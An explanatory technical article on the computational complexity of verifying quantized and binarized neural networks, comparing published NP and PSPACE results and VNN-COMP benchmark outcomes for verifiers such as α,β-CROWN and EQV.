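NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponential time. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists expect its hardest problems to lie outside NP. A problem is hard for a class if a program can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

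For real-valued networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies one set of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the corresponding question for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the output condition is a bit-vector formula, which can combine whole strings of bits with "and", "or" and "not". They concluded that verification of quantized networks lags behind that of real-valued networks partly because the problem is harder.

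Their proof translates statements such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that differs from x₁" into networks. Each variable gets a neuron whose bits list the variable's value in every possible case. The cases here are x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, so the neuron for x₁ always outputs 01. The value of x₂ may depend on x₁, so the neuron for x₂ can output any two bits. If it outputs 10, it differs from 01 in both positions, so the statement is true.

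The statement "there is an x₂ that differs from every x₁" requires a single choice of x₂, so the neuron for x₂ copies one bit into both positions and outputs 00 or 11. Neither string differs from 01 in both positions, so the statement is false.

With 40 "for every" variables there are 2^40 cases, and each neuron needs about a trillion bits. But the problem description only has to state this width, which takes 41 binary digits. The network builds these long bit strings by repeated doubling, using one shift and one addition to turn a block of bits into two copies of itself. With k "for every" variables, each needs at most 2k + 4 neurons. The bit-vector formula then checks all the cases at once.

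In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Eric Alsmann, Martin Lange and Marco Sälzer found exactly when this extra difficulty arises. If the weights are already quantized, writing down a b-bit weight takes b bits, so the bit width can't be exponentially larger than the description of the network. A counterexample is then short, and a program can check it by running the network. This puts the problem in NP for both linear and bit-vector specifications.

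The proof by Henzinger and colleagues avoids this limit because its weights are only 0, 1 and −1. They take one or two symbols to write as ordinary numbers, however wide the arithmetic is. The table gives the results for each combination:

| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | not applicable |
| Weights already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
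| Rational weights, fixed-point format with its width given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

(NEXPTIME is like NP but allows certificates of exponential length.)

The complexity therefore rises above NP only when the weights are given as rational numbers, the width is a separate number written in binary, and the specification is a bit-vector formula. Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the quantized network, while Alsmann and colleagues, in their introduction, attribute it to the specification language. According to the table, neither alone raises the complexity above NP.

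None of this raises the complexity of the usual problem, in which the network has a fixed width, such as 8 bits, and local robustness amounts to one linear condition for each rival class. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their specification language can express more than most practical specifications need.

The NP results for linear specifications in the last three rows have weaker support than the others. Their proof uses a bound on the size of solutions to linear programs, which involve no rounding, without showing that the bound still applies when the network rounds its values. Conclusions about networks with ordinary bit widths don't depend on these results.

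Alsmann and colleagues show that PSPACE is enough for fixed-point formats by using an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs one binary digit at a time, starting with the least significant. It stores only its position, the carries, a record of the rounding and which neurons are active, which takes little memory even if the numbers have a trillion digits. In floating point, adding two numbers requires first shifting one by the difference between their exponents, and the automaton would have to store all the digits in between. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether verification is harder for general floating point.

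Verification remains hard in the worst case at low precision. A ReLU network can represent any Boolean formula that joins three-literal clauses with AND, so checking whether its output can reach 1 decides whether the formula is satisfiable. If s literals of a clause are true, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 1 when s is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding these values for n clauses, subtracting n − 1 and applying ReLU gives 1 only if every clause is true. If the inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, every value is a small integer, so no rounding occurs. Cheng and colleagues showed that verification is NP-complete even for binarized networks.

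### Why the same complexity class can hide a practical gap

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound verifiers for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued ones, but this conclusion is about worst cases. A program can translate any NP-complete problem into any other in polynomial time, but the translation can still be too large to solve. Bit-blasting is such a translation, and it can produce millions of clauses even for a small network.

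Once a solver has fixed which neurons of a real-valued ReLU network are active, the network is linear, and linear programming can solve the remaining problem in polynomial time. Fixing the active neurons in a quantized network still leaves a rounding step in every neuron, so the remaining problem is an integer program.

The difference shows in the first hidden neuron of the small 6-bit network, whose value z before rounding lies between −4.125 and 7.875 at radius 4. For an ordinary ReLU, a linear relaxation encloses the graph in a triangle, which allows the output to be up to 2.7 too high. Splitting at z = 0 removes this error, because the output is exactly 0 on one side and z on the other. The quantized neuron has nine possible outputs, from 0 to 8. After the same split, a relaxation must still allow any output from z − 0.5 to z + 0.5 on the positive side, and only further splits can narrow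 this range. Henzinger and colleagues argue that the exponential number of steps makes methods based on linear programming "extremely inefficient".

This is too pessimistic when the correct class leads by a wide margin. Suppose a class score depends on 100 hidden neurons through weights of magnitude 0.1. Rounding the hidden neurons can change the score by at most 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 steps. If the lead is larger than rounding could erase, the relaxation proves robustness without splitting on any integer variable. With 8-bit outputs, 5 steps are 2% of the range from 0 to 255, but with 4-bit outputs they are a third of the range from 0 to 15. The relaxation therefore tends to be looser at low precision, although a 4-bit neuron has far fewer steps.

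A binarized neuron has only two possible outputs, so one split fixes its value. But before the split, if the neuron's sum can have either sign, the relaxation allows every output from −1 to +1 when the sum is near zero. Bounds computed through several layers of these neurons therefore become too loose to be useful.

### The traffic-sign benchmark

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, has run since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, held in Lisbon. The results below are from the 2025 edition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In that edition, verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

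One of its 25 benchmarks consists of binarized networks that recognize German traffic signs. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara supplied three networks, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters and accuracies of 81.5%, 95.3% and 96.5%. The benchmark tests each network on three images at five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), for a total of 45 cases with a time limit of eight minutes each.

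*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) gives several reasons why these networks are difficult to verify, including their size, their inputs of up to 12,000 values, their 43 classes and their lack of sparsity. The fastest results for binarized networks, by Jia and Rinard, relied on setting most of the weights to zero.

In the 2023 competition, four of the seven tools could handle the benchmark. They settled between 6 and 36 of the 45 cases each, and some of the answers were wrong. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, had results for the benchmark. It found counterexamples in 43 cases, proved robustness in none and left two undecided.

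The organizers checked counterexamples by running the network on them and recorded no wrong answers for this benchmark. No other tool's results were available to compare with those of α,β-CROWN, but running the network on a counterexample is enough to confirm it.

The absence of proofs is weak evidence against the verifier, because 43 of the properties are false and at most two proofs were possible. The benchmark shows that searching for adversarial examples works on binarized networks with more than a million parameters, but it gives almost no evidence about whether proving robustness does. It also shows that these networks are fragile. Nine of the cases have a radius of 1, the smallest in the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN left only two cases undecided in total, so at least seven of those nine images have an adversarial example at that radius.

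Across the 2025 edition, some counterexamples violated the property on the hardware where a tool found them but not on the organizers' hardware, because of floating-point rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The traffic-sign result was the same both times. An integer network would avoid the problem as long as the processors round and clamp the same way.

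### How large the verified networks are

The other VNN-COMP benchmarks show what verifiers of real-valued networks can do. The table compares α,β-CROWN's results with EQV's result on its largest network, which has about 669,000 weights.

| Network | Arithmetic | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | real-valued | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
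| TinyImageNet classifier | real-valued | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Two CIFAR-100 classifiers | real-valued | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Two vision transformers | real-valued | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Three traffic-sign networks | binarized | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| EQV's largest, MNIST, radius 4 | 8-bit integers | 0.67 million | 88 | 1 | 11 |

The largest real-valued network has about 200 times as many parameters as EQV's, but this ratio overstates the difference in what the verifiers can do. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change in an input of 150,528 values, while EQV's cases allow all 784 pixels to change. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, however, are harder than random samples would be, because their designers removed images that a simple method could prove robust.

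Network size is also a poor guide to how difficult verification is. The transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG16, yet more than a third of their cases remained undecided, even though their designers had already kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one type of layer with a simpler one. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas a transformer also multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. These products are hard to bound with linear functions, even without quantization.

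The real-valued results aren't all reliable. One benchmark consists of 50 cases that all have a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof must be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. These earned points under the strict scoring but were penalized under the scoring with a tolerance. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark.

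Quantized language models are much larger than any of these networks. A model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It has 12,000 times as many weights as EQV's largest network and 58 times as many as VGG16. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with 4-bit weights in November 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

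Such models are usually only partially quantized, and their neuron outputs remain in 16-bit floating point. The integer methods would therefore not apply directly, and a bit-exact proof would have to account for floating-point rounding and the order of additions, in addition to handling the size of the model.

Some networks intended for safety-critical equipment are much smaller. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 cases for the real-valued versions. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters each. Exact integer methods have handled networks in this size range, though the difficulty also depends on the property and the input region.

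### An inherent limit or missing tools

The case for an inherent limit now rests on the staircase and on how little extra computing power has helped. For example, a longer time limit hardly helped EQV on its largest network at radius 8. The PSPACE result no longer supports the case, because standard robustness problems are NP-complete for both quantized and real-valued networks.

General-purpose SAT solvers show a similar pattern. At the 2026 SAT Competition, according to KIT (2026), the best sequential solver solved 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. Mallob, a parallel solver from KIT (the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology), solved 300 on 32 processor cores with a 1,000-second limit, and 301 on 800 cores with a 200-second limit. The extra cores made up for the much shorter time limit but hardly increased the number of formulas solved. The formulas came from many fields,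 so these results are only indirect evidence about neural networks. KIT's team has also entered Bitwuzllob in the SMT competition. It is a massively parallel solver for bit-precise problems, which include bit-exact verification of neural networks.

The argument that missing tools hold back exact verification starts with what made real-valued verification fast. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on one design, in which a graphics processor computes linear bounds for the whole network while the program repeatedly splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. α,β-CROWN combines at least seven published methods of this kind, and its team reports that the latest addition cut the problem size and running time by more than half in one application. In contrast, QVIP, EQV and the encoding by Mistry and colleagues leave the exact search to Gurobi, running on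 ordinary processors.

Quantized networks have also been rare in the competition. None of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 is described as a multi-bit integer network. The traffic-sign benchmark was in the extended track, meaning fewer than half of the participating teams voted to include it in the main track.

Better bounds have already helped greatly with integer networks and account for most of EQV's success at radius 4. Some of the components needed to go further exist. PyRAT, which came third in 2025, can analyse the floor function (rounding down), and α,β-CROWN can split cases on many nonlinear functions besides ReLU. A GPU-based verifier for integer networks could allow half a step for rounding in its bounds and split a neuron's integer range whenever this allowance prevented a proof.

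Such a verifier would probably help most when the correct class scores well above the others, because it could then settle most cases without splitting on individual integers. When the gap is smaller than the possible rounding error, the verifier might have to consider up to 256 values for an 8-bit neuron, compared with two cases for a ReLU, and faster hardware would not remove that difference.

The collision-avoidance networks allow the closest comparison between real-valued and fixed-point arithmetic. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 cases for the real-valued versions, with a limit of under two minutes each. In 2022, Mistry and colleagues checked 180 queries on fixed-point versions, and the bit-vector method settled all but five. The computers and time limits differed, but the integer methods came close to the real-valued ones on these small networks, which have only five inputs. The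 gap is much wider for image classifiers, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and nobody has run an integer verifier on them with the kind of search that α,β-CROWN uses.
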